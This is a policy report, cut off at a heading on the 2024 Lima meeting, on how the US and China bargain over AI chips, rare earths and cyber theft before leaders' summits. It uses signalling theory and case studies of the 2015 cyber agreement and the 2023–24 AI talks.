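# US–China Bargaining over AI Before Leaders' Summits, and What the Summits Agree

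## How governments bargain before a summit, and what a summit can produce

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their presidents have discussed it repeatedly at their meetings since 2023. In the weeks before a meeting, one of the governments often announces something about AI, such as a limit on chip sales, a plan for a world AI organisation, or an accusation of theft. Here, a "pre-summit move" means any such step made public in the eight weeks before a leaders' meeting, whatever its purpose. The meeting then tends to produce a few sentences about AI. Whether the moves are related to those sentences is a question about bargaining, and most of the tools for answering it predate AI.

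Seven meetings matter for the question, and an eighth is due.

| Date | Place | Presidents | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 September 2015 | Washington | Obama and Xi | State visit |
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Alongside the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi | Alongside APEC |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi | Alongside APEC |
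| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | State visit |
| 24 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | State visit |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Alongside APEC |
| 14–15 December 2026 (expected) | Miami | Trump and Xi | Alongside the G20 summit of large economies |

The 2015 meeting, which concerned cyber theft, is a precedent for the later ones. Trump says Xi will attend the Miami meeting, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). In May, the Washington think tank CSIS could already list all four of the 2026 meetings in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*. Both governments therefore know months ahead when they will next want something to trade.

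### What each side can withhold

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, using many thousands at a time for the largest models. American firms dominate the supply of the most advanced ones, as ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes. Washington turns that position into leverage through export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. Officials can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, and Beijing may make concessions to get a more favourable decision. The bargaining has mainly been over two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. The leverage probably weakens with use, since a Chinese firm that cannot buy American chips has a strong reason to buy and improve Chinese ones. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expected still tighter controls and thought they would backfire.

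A model is the trained program that answers when someone types into a chatbot. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can choose its customers, and its government can press it to turn some away. American firms have a narrow lead in models, according to Stanford figures that ChinaFile cites. Chinese firms have responded with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download these numbers, and nobody can take them back. This weakens an American threat to withhold access, and it wins users abroad. Models can also give leverage by alarming people. ChinaFile suggests that Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities from the American company Anthropic, alarmed US officials into opening talks with China on guardrails. If so, a powerful model can lead its own government to negotiate, as well as the rival one.

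Rare earths are seventeen metals, several of which go into the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and disk drives. Semafor's *Trump's China trip planning still scattershot, sources say* (2026) calls China's control over rare earths a "critical chokepoint", and CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) describes years of Chinese export restrictions as a tool of geopolitical leverage. A car factory without magnets can stop within weeks, while a shortage of chips slows an AI laboratory over months. In 2025 the two governments threatened each other with sweeping export controls. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), judged that these controls would have paralysed global supply chains, and that each government now recognises how much harm the other can still do. According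 to Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026), by May 2026 Washington wanted only three concrete results from Beijing: a continued flow of rare earths, a board to manage trade, and Chinese promises to buy American goods.

### How officials prepare a summit

Leaders traditionally schedule a summit only after lower-ranking officials have spent months or even years narrowing the disagreements, according to Richard Haass (2018), a former American diplomat. The officials settle the text, leave open the few points that only a president can concede, and save the welcome items for the leaders to announce.

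Sarah Beran, who handled China at the White House under President Biden, described summit preparations in the US-China Business Council's *Trump-Xi Summit*, an interview from before the 2026 Beijing visit. From six weeks to two months ahead, officials are occupied mainly with logistics, because a state visit moves about 900 people across the Pacific. This leaves them less time for the substance of the talks. Each government must first agree internally on what to ask for, and the request has to be specific. For example, she said, a general Chinese promise to do more about the chemicals used to make illegal drugs changes nothing inside the Chinese system, so American agencies must work out which police actions they want from which ministry.

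An agreement on AI is harder to prepare than one on soybeans, because a government that has not decided who speaks for it on AI will struggle to bring a precise text to a summit. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American bodies have some part in governing advanced AI, and none is clearly in charge of model testing, release decisions, or diplomacy with China about the models' risks. China has a similar problem.

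The Trump administration has also departed from the custom. Haass complained in 2018 that Trump had reversed the sequence. In March 2026, barely three weeks before a visit then planned for the end of that month, Semafor reported that the White House had no final list of travelers, while Chinese officials expect summits to be highly choreographed and negotiated far in advance. Policy Magazine's *Letter from Washington* adds that real bargaining takes place only between the two presidents and, below them, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. More junior officials, especially American ones, lack the authority to make trades.

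Even so, officials have done some of the bargaining before the presidents met. They agreed the outline of the Busan deal on a Sunday, and Trump aimed to close it with Xi that Thursday, according to Semafor's *US, China near trade deal ahead of Trump, Xi meeting* (2025). The trade board took longer. The US trade representative suggested it after talks with Chinese officials in Paris in March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Expect Ahead of Next Week’s Trump-Xi Summit*, and the two governments confirmed it only when their presidents met in May.

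### Readouts, and what kind of promise they record

After a meeting, each government publishes its own account, called a readout. Each side writes for its own public and can leave out whatever it likes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the White House fact sheet after the Beijing summit mentioned rare earths, while China's main readout did not.

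Specialists disagree about how much such gaps matter. Gabriel Wildau, an analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), found only "minor inconsistencies" between the two accounts of Beijing. Beran told the US-China Business Council that discrepancies are significant because they show where the friction will come. She cites Busan, where the two governments described their agreement on rare-earth licences differently. A week later the White House changed its text without announcing it, she suspects under Chinese pressure. For AI, Beran's view seems safer. A trade readout covers dozens of items, so a mismatch in one matters less, but the AI portion may be a single sentence, and if one side omits it, the two accounts have nothing in common on AI. An item is good evidence of an agreement if it appears in both readouts, and is otherwise one government's claim.

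Readouts can also leave out things both sides agreed to. Beran considers it clear that Washington made an unpublished promise after Busan to hold off on measures against China. Outsiders can detect such a promise only through leaks or by noticing what a government stops doing.

Leaders usually announce political commitments, which are promises between governments that are not binding under international law. A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates legal duties, so a government that breaks it acts unlawfully. Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, warned against expecting them to produce an AI treaty.

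### Bargaining chips, cheap talk and costly signals

A bargaining chip is a measure that a government adopts or keeps in order to trade away. Its value depends on how much the other side would give up to have it removed.

Governments also make moves to change what the other side believes. Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make or abandon without penalty, such as a speech in favour of AI safety. A government can give that speech whether or not it means it, so the speech alone doesn't show that it is sincere. But *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) discusses models in which cheap talk carries information when governments negotiate over several issues, although it would carry none on a single issue. The intuition is that stressing one demand means playing down another. By that logic, a short list of American aims for Beijing that omitted AI safety was informative, even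 though it was cheap talk.

A costly signal is an act that shows a government's intent because it carries a cost that a government without that intent would not accept. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which separates two ways of making a signal costly. A government can sink costs by bearing them immediately, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to bear costs later if it retreats, typically by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. The Georgetown University research centre CSET has applied the idea to AI, treating expensive testing facilities as a sunk cost and a public pledge to test models as a way of tying hands.

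An example with invented numbers shows how a signal works and how it fails. Suppose a government is considering a rule against selling AI chips to its rival. If it issues the rule, it loses 5 through lost sales and retaliation. The government may be resolute, meaning that it intends to hold a hard line, or bluffing. If its rival believes it is resolute, a resolute government gains 8 and a bluffing one gains 3. A government that issues no rule gains nothing.

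| Invented numbers | Resolute government | Bluffing government |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 8 | 3 |
| Net result if the rule costs 5 for good | 8 − 5 = 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Net result if the author later recovers 4 of the 5 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

When the loss from issuing a rule is permanent, only a resolute government issues it, so the rival can safely infer resolve. If the government can withdraw the rule after the meeting and recover 4 of the 5 units it lost, its net loss is only 1. Both resolute and irresolute governments are willing to accept that loss, so the rival learns nothing about resolve from the rule.

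The last row slightly overstates the payoffs, because the rival learns nothing from a rule that both kinds of government issue. If the rival starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely, and being half believed brings half the gain, the resolute government nets 4 − 1 = 3 and the bluffing one nets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Both still issue the rule, so the rival still thinks they are equally likely. Bluffing becomes worthwhile once the refund exceeds 2, because below that a bluff loses more than the 3 it can gain.

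Tying hands can make the signal credible again. If the president publicly swears never to trade the rule away, and would lose 4 in standing by doing so, that loss cancels the 4 recovered by withdrawing the rule. The government then loses the full 5 even if it withdraws the rule, so a bluffing government no longer imposes it. But the promise also makes the rule a poor bargaining chip, because the president now loses standing by trading it away. The same tension appears in all the chip cases, since the difficulty of dropping a measure makes it a better signal but a worse bargaining chip.

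The effect of a refund also depends on when the government receives it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, describes "reducible costs", which a government recovers if it carries out its threat. Buying weapons early is one example, since a war would require them anyway. This kind of refund makes a threat more believable, while a refund for backing down, as in the example above, makes it less believable.

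Quek also tested how people read these signals, with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that one country had threatened war over territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely it was to follow through. With sunk costs and tied hands, a threat that cost 10 was more believable than one that cost nothing, but a threat that cost 2 was not. The participants were not foreign policy officials, but Quek cites another study in which elites judged costly signals much as the public did. If these results carry over to summits, a mildly inconvenient chip rule may not make a government's position any more believable.

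Even if a government gives something up to send an honest signal in May, that signal may be a poor guide to its policy in November. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the standard models treat a government's aims as fixed, while in reality officials leave and those who stay change their minds.

### Why timing does not show purpose

Comparing the meetings requires three records for each: what the two governments did in the eight weeks before, the text they agreed, and what they did in the months after. Their later conduct is especially useful because a measure that a government drops soon after a meeting looks more like a bargaining chip than one it keeps for years.

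Timing on its own shows very little. Before the September 2026 meeting, The Star's *Chinese executives may join Xi’s US trip* (2026) described "near-regular actions" between the two countries across many sectors, and said that both were trying to shield the summit from them. When actions are that frequent, some will fall before a summit by chance. If a "pre-summit move" is any action in the eight weeks before a meeting, an action on a randomly chosen date in 2026 would have qualified more often than not. Shenzhen came exactly eight weeks after Washington, and Miami less than four weeks after Shenzhen, so the periods before these three meetings covered every day from 30 July to 14 December. Adding the eight weeks before Beijing brings the total to more than half the year.

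An official's offer to lift a measure in return for something, or records showing that a government moved a planned date to fall before the meeting, would be better evidence that the measure was meant for bargaining. A regular schedule can be evidence against that purpose. Many Chinese AI proposals, for example, appear at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which takes place in July whether or not the presidents are about to meet.

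## Washington, September 2015: a threat of sanctions and a promise on cyber theft

After most US–China summits, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a promise changed what either government did. The promise about cyber theft that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 is an exception, because private security firms were already tracking Chinese hackers inside company networks. The firms could look for a change, and one published a count.

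The two governments disagreed about which kinds of hacking were acceptable. American officials regarded spying for military or political secrets as normal, and their own agencies did it, but they objected to hackers stealing companies' secrets to benefit Chinese competitors. China denied conducting any cyber operations. Adam Segal, a cyber specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls in the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* that many analysts expected Beijing to reject the American distinction because it saw all hacking as adding to national power. Leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had also suggested that the agency spied on foreign companies such as the Brazilian oil firm Petrobras.

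### The sanctions threat

The sanctions threat rested on an executive order that Obama signed on 1 April 2015, the White House's *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015). It allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of foreigners who carried out serious cyber attacks or stole trade secrets on a large scale. It also covered any foreign company that used such secrets knowing that hackers had stolen them. The rule on companies was probably the greater threat to China, because a large exporter is more likely than a military hacker to keep money in the United States. The order did not name China, and it came almost six months before the summit, too early to count as a pre-summit move.

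The threat against China itself came within the eight weeks. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing "unprecedented" sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals, and might decide within two weeks. *US Preparing Sanctions Over Alleged Chinese Cybertheft* (Beattie, 2015) cited an official who said the targets would be large multinational firms. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) put the likely number at about five. Officials were also angry about a separate theft of some 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. That theft gave Chinese industry no direct benefit, but its severity persuaded officials that they had to act firmly.

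The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, doubted the threats and expected symbolic sanctions at most, because the administration had talked of such measures for years and seldom taken any, and because American firms had more to lose than to gain if the conflict escalated. He thought the leaks did harm because a visibly undecided government deters nobody. A government certainly risks much less by leaking a threat than by imposing sanctions. But Xi was about to make his first state visit to Washington, and even a doubtful threat could spoil it.

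Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party official in charge of law enforcement and security, to Washington from 9 to 12 September. Meng brought officials from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet regulator, according to The Diplomat (2015). He met the secretary of homeland security, the director of the FBI and the national security adviser, Susan Rice. The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) described his meeting with Rice as a "frank and open exchange". The two sides talked all through Friday night, and China Daily (2015) then reported an "important consensus" on fighting cyber crime.

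The following Monday a senior American official told the Washington Post that the two sides had reached an agreement and that Washington would impose no sanctions before the visit. Emptywheel's blog post *Cyber-Unicorn Journalists Shocked the Unicorn Didn't Appear, Again* (2015) reproduces the remark, which linked the agreement and the sanctions decision closely enough to suggest an exchange. Hackett's *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (2015) reports a different reason, which another anonymous official gave Reuters: the administration wanted to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit". Both motives may have contributed. Washington postponed the sanctions but did not renounce them. On 16 September, two days after the first official's remark, Obama was still telling business leaders that his government was preparing measures against China. He called the theft of trade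 secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

### The exact promise

On 25 September the presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". In the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the promise also covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but applies only to theft meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

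Because of that limit, the promise doesn't cover most espionage. Chinese hackers would break it by copying the designs of an airliner for a Chinese manufacturer, but not by copying the designs of an American fighter jet for the Chinese air force. The theft of the US government's personnel records also fell outside it, and James Clapper, the director of US national intelligence, had said of that operation that he "kind of salutes them". Many stolen files could serve either commercial or military purposes. Segal points out that a government could defend the theft of such dual-use technology on security grounds, and that the words "knowingly support" might encourage it to leave the hacking to criminal gangs. Read literally, though, the promise also protects companies from other countries, such as Japan or Germany.

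Both governments published the promise in nearly the same words, which is rare for a summit. *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes it in full. The list's trade section has another version, which covers theft by any means but uses "should not" where the cyber text uses "will".

The presidents' remarks at their joint press conference showed less agreement than the text did. Obama said he had told Xi that he would use sanctions and other tools against cyber criminals, for both past and future acts. He added that Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Xi admitted no wrongdoing and said that China "strongly opposes and combats" the theft of commercial secrets, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

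The promise was a political commitment, with no inspections or penalties. The two governments set up ministerial talks, to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, with the same four Chinese bodies that had come with Meng. But the ministers were to review only how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cyber crime. Nobody was assigned to check whether the governments themselves had stopped stealing. Officials were to use the hotline only when one of those requests ran into trouble. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) quotes a commentary that doubted anyone would pick up. The Chinese military had not answered an older hotline during several tests, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001.

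The talks at least took place. In December 2015 officials agreed on guidelines for requesting help, and in spring 2016 they rehearsed an incident together. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, China sent senior people to the second round in June 2016 even after the American homeland security secretary withdrew because of a mass shooting in Orlando. By August the Chinese police ministry said the hotline was running. After a third round in December, Rice pressed Guo Shengkun, the Chinese state councillor who had co-chaired it, on "fully adhering" to the commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). China also made a similar promise to Britain, and in November 2015 the G20 governments accepted the same rule.

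### What FireEye counted

The best evidence on whether the hacking fell is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study that the American security company FireEye published nine months after the summit. It reviews activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving the Chinese state. FireEye counted a compromise when a group entered a victim's network remotely, so failed phishing emails did not count. Its data came from the networks of hacked clients who had called in its investigators, networks it monitored for customers, and networks running its detection products. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

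Intrusions recorded by FireEye fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). An analyst at the company told FCW that it had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw only 13 break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

But the decline had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that someone might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the meeting. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, wrote that American intelligence officials largely agreed with the company's conclusions.

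The count has weaknesses. FireEye's customers are not a random sample of companies. Monthly figures of 60 or 70 would soon add up to more than 262, so the monthly chart evidently counts each intrusion in every month it remained active. The decline could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often or that they stayed for less time. Victims also discover some intrusions months or years late, so later investigations might have raised the figures for 2015 and 2016, as emptywheel objected. Late discovery would mostly affect the final months, so it could exaggerate the decline but is a poor explanation for one that started two years before the study appeared.

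A more serious problem is that FireEye counted intrusions of every kind, while the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. China could have kept the promise while hacking defence contractors every week, or broken it with a few commercial thefts. FireEye could usually judge a group's purpose from its targets and the data it took, but not always. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, one group collected files at an American technology company on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them. FireEye saw no data leave, so even these cases do not prove that China broke its promise.

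American officials were cautious for the same reason. Bill Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, said in November 2015 that companies had given "no indication" of any change. In June 2016 a senior official told Reuters that the government was "still doing an assessment". John Carlin, an assistant attorney general, soon confirmed FireEye's finding that the attacks had become fewer and more focused, but this did not show that China was keeping its promise.

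### The accusations of 2018

The Trump administration was less hesitant. In March 2018 it completed a trade investigation, and the White House (2018) announced that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions into, and theft from," the networks of American companies. The investigators described over a decade of such intrusions, in a passage that Asia Times quotes. Because this finding covers the whole period, it does not show how much of the theft came after September 2015. The State Department cited the finding when it said that the United States was "closely monitoring" China's adherence to the 2015 commitments, Inside Cybersecurity reported.

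In a November 2018 update, the US trade representative claimed that Chinese cyber theft had grown in "frequency and sophistication" since March. Part of the evidence, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*, was a security firm's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply in the third quarter. This rise may well mean more theft of trade secrets, but it does not show who ordered it. The timing also calls for some caution, because the update came in the middle of a tariff war and shortly before Trump was to meet Xi in Buenos Aires, as the Associated Press' *US says China hacking increasing ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* noted.

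In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with stealing companies' secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security, in a campaign from about 2006 to 2018. If the charges are true, the hacking continued through the months when FireEye's count was lowest.

China denied wrongdoing throughout. Asked about the November update, a foreign ministry spokesman referred American officials to a Chinese white paper that claimed the country "firmly protects" intellectual property, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*. Because Beijing had never admitted to commercial hacking, the two governments had no agreed baseline for measuring improvement.

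### Why the intrusions fell

The order of events rules out some simple stories.

| Date | Possible cause | FireEye's count of active intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | The security firm Mandiant, later part of FireEye, exposes a Chinese military hacking unit | About 60 |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese military officers | More than 70 in April, then falling from the middle of the year |
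| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order | Already falling |
| August–September 2015 | Officials threaten sanctions, and Xi makes the promise | A further drop before the visit |
| December 2015 | China places its military cyber forces under a new command | Fewer than five by May 2016 |

The sanctions threat cannot have started the decline, which was already a year old, but it probably led to the promise. Segal wrote in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* that the threat "seemed to have worked", and China accepted a distinction that many analysts had expected it to refuse. The threat may also explain the extra drop before the visit. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, listed it as one of several causes that "all contributed".

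The timing of the charges against the five officers fits the start of the decline much better. Goldsmith had dismissed the charges as close to symbolic because none of the five was likely to appear in an American court. But unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the charges had pushed much of the hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security. If so, the charges changed who did the stealing and perhaps made it harder to spot, so they were less successful than one would think from the falling count.

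Xi also had reasons of his own to rein in the army's hackers. He took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for private ends, as military hackers do when they steal for companies on the side. The fall in hacking in other countries fits this account, because American charges gave China little reason to spare Japanese or German firms. But the foreign evidence is limited to 80 cases in 25 countries. The new military command came too late to have started the decline. A single order from the top might have produced a coordinated change in how the groups operated, but FireEye saw no such change.

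Better concealment is the hardest explanation to test, because hackers who avoid detection are not counted. The 2018 charges give it some support. But hackers would have had to hide a great deal of activity to account for a fall of more than 90 per cent, and FireEye's investigators were still catching several of the groups in early 2016. Most likely, the charges and Xi's reforms together reduced the army's easily detected, large-scale hacking from 2014, while more careful groups carried on. In that case, the threat of sanctions produced a clear promise and a working set of talks but added little to a decline already under way.

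## Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024: the first AI talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

In 2015 the Obama administration held back its sanctions while Xi visited Washington. In 2023 the Biden administration instead tightened its limits on AI chips on 17 October, 29 days before Biden received Xi at Woodside, and it never loosened them. Over the next year the two governments held their first official talks on AI, and their presidents then endorsed a single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

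### The chip rule of 17 October 2023

The rule closed a gap in an earlier one. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department had begun to require licences for sales to China of the most powerful chips from Nvidia, AMD and other American designers. The 2022 rule covered only chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, that exchanged data more slowly but had almost the same computing power as its best products.

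The 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed. Officials now scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Any AI chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. The A800 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and needed one. Another test divided the score by the chip's area, to stop designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The department also required licences for sales to dozens of other countries, because Chinese buyers might obtain the chips there. Nvidia later designed the H20 to stay within the new limits, which made the chip worth bargaining over.

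The rule counts as a pre-summit move, but there is little evidence that officials meant to trade it away. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she expected to update the controls at least once a year, and this update came a year and ten days after the original. American officials had also warned Beijing that it was coming, as a government might do if it hoped to limit the friction. The rule was also expensive, since Nvidia had been earning between a fifth and a quarter of its data-centre revenue in China and the other affected countries. Because Biden never withdrew the rule, the United States recovered none of that cost, and Beijing had good reason to believe that he meant to keep it in place.

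### The weapons pledge that did not appear

On 18 October, Xi presented China's own set of proposals for world AI governance. By the week of the summit, the press expected something about weapons. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, cited unnamed sources who said the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control of nuclear warheads.

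The presidents made no such promise. Biden announced only that the two governments would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI. The specialists cited in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) had doubted beforehand that the presidents would go further, because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on its military use of AI. The American ambassador to APEC had told reporters that he did not expect an agreement.

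A ban on autonomous weapons might have changed little. China counts a weapon as autonomous only if humans can neither oversee it nor switch it off once it is released. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban while building almost any drone it liked.

The nuclear half of the pledge looked easier. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. But the United States had recently had trouble getting other governments to agree to this. In February 2023 it had proposed a declaration on military AI with a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, then removed the sentence because it might have deterred governments that were otherwise willing to sign. Even without the sentence, China did not join the declaration, though 45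 other countries did.

Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* adds that Washington and Beijing had seldom discussed military AI directly, and that the United States had already committed itself to human control over nuclear decisions. Washington therefore couldn't offer Beijing that commitment in exchange. Instead, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was to keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

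### What the two governments thought they had agreed

Both governments announced talks on AI, but they described them differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which gives the purpose of the talks as to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks among areas for "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on illegal drugs, and mentions neither risk nor safety. In the Chinese version, Biden also offered to strengthen cooperation on AI, an offer that the White House readout does not mention.

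The two governments' accounts of the conversation were more consistent on their dispute over technology. According to the Chinese ministry, Xi complained that American export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asked Biden to take tangible steps to lift sanctions. According to the White House, Biden replied, in effect, that he would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used against American security.

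If an item in both readouts is good evidence of an agreement, then the presidents had agreed to hold talks but not on what the talks were for. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted that the Chinese wording was vaguer and warned that much would depend on which Chinese agency took charge. The Cyberspace Administration wrote China's domestic AI rules, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had just led the Chinese delegation to a British summit on AI safety. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, predicted in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* that Beijing would use the new channel "to complain about tech controls".

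### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The talks took six months to arrange and lasted a day. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, rather than either of the agencies Sheehan had named.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, technology director at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, acting technology envoy at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
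| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Main subject | Risks of advanced AI | Benefits and risks of AI, and a leading role for the United Nations |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on China's AI sector |

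American officials had kept expectations low. At a briefing on the eve of the meeting, reported by Han (2024) in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, they said the two sides would explain how each defined "risk" and "safety" and how each dealt with them at home. The two sides would not issue a joint statement or plan joint research. The American limits on technology were "not up for negotiation", although Washington was willing to open a channel for discussing them.

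One of the officials said that one reason for attending was that the United States would have more credibility with other countries on AI if they saw it engaging seriously with Beijing. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that Beijing had similar motives, since it hoped to gain insight and influence and to look like a responsible power. Both governments could therefore get much of what they wanted just by attending. A Project Syndicate commentary that August described the result as "lip service to dialogue".

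The next day each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reports a "candid and constructive discussion" in which the Americans raised the misuse of AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. Military use was probably part of it, since an official had complained at the earlier briefing that China was rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and security work, often in ways that weakened the security of the United States and its allies.

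The Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, says China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. It also says that both sides recognised AI's opportunities and risks and would carry out what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. Geopolitechs summed up the day as "no agreement or material outcome".

### Why no second round followed

Americans who worked on the talks or studied them mostly blame the choice of delegates. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire writes that Washington sent leading technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, so he was well placed to know, but he also wants much tighter controls, and his account supports that case by treating China's interest in safety talks as a way of getting technology. Singer (2026) is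 more hopeful about such talks but describes the delegations in much the same way in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) agree that the delegations did not match and say that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They also describe the meeting as focused on military AI, which is harder to reconcile with the two official accounts, neither of which mentions the military.

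The lists of delegates support this explanation only in part. Most of the Chinese bodies represented deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet, and on paper China brought more technical agencies than the United States did. The lists name institutions, not people, so the science ministry may have sent someone from its foreign relations office. Still, a difference in instructions seems a better explanation than a shortage of experts. At Woodside the White House had announced talks about risk and Beijing had announced talks about cooperation, and each delegation came to Geneva to hold the talks its own government had described. For China, cooperation on AI would have to include access to chips.

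Beijing also wanted the United States to ease its chip controls. Singer describes a possible "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would do so and China would promise stronger safety measures. By his account, the Biden administration rejected the idea in 2024, and he thought Washington should reject it again in 2026. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at RSIS in Singapore, expected in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that the controls would remain contentious, especially as Washington was considering new limits on exports of AI models as well as chips.

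Beijing nevertheless seemed at least as interested in a second round as Washington did. Sullivan met Wang Yi outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold another round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting* (2024) mentions "next steps" on several Woodside commitments, including AI safety, but no second round.

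The two governments did not hold a second round of AI talks before Biden left office in January 2025, and neither publicly explained why. The American election was ten weeks away when Sullivan met Wang. Beijing may have preferred to wait for the next president, and Washington had little to gain from hearing the same protest again.

### Lima, 16 November 2024

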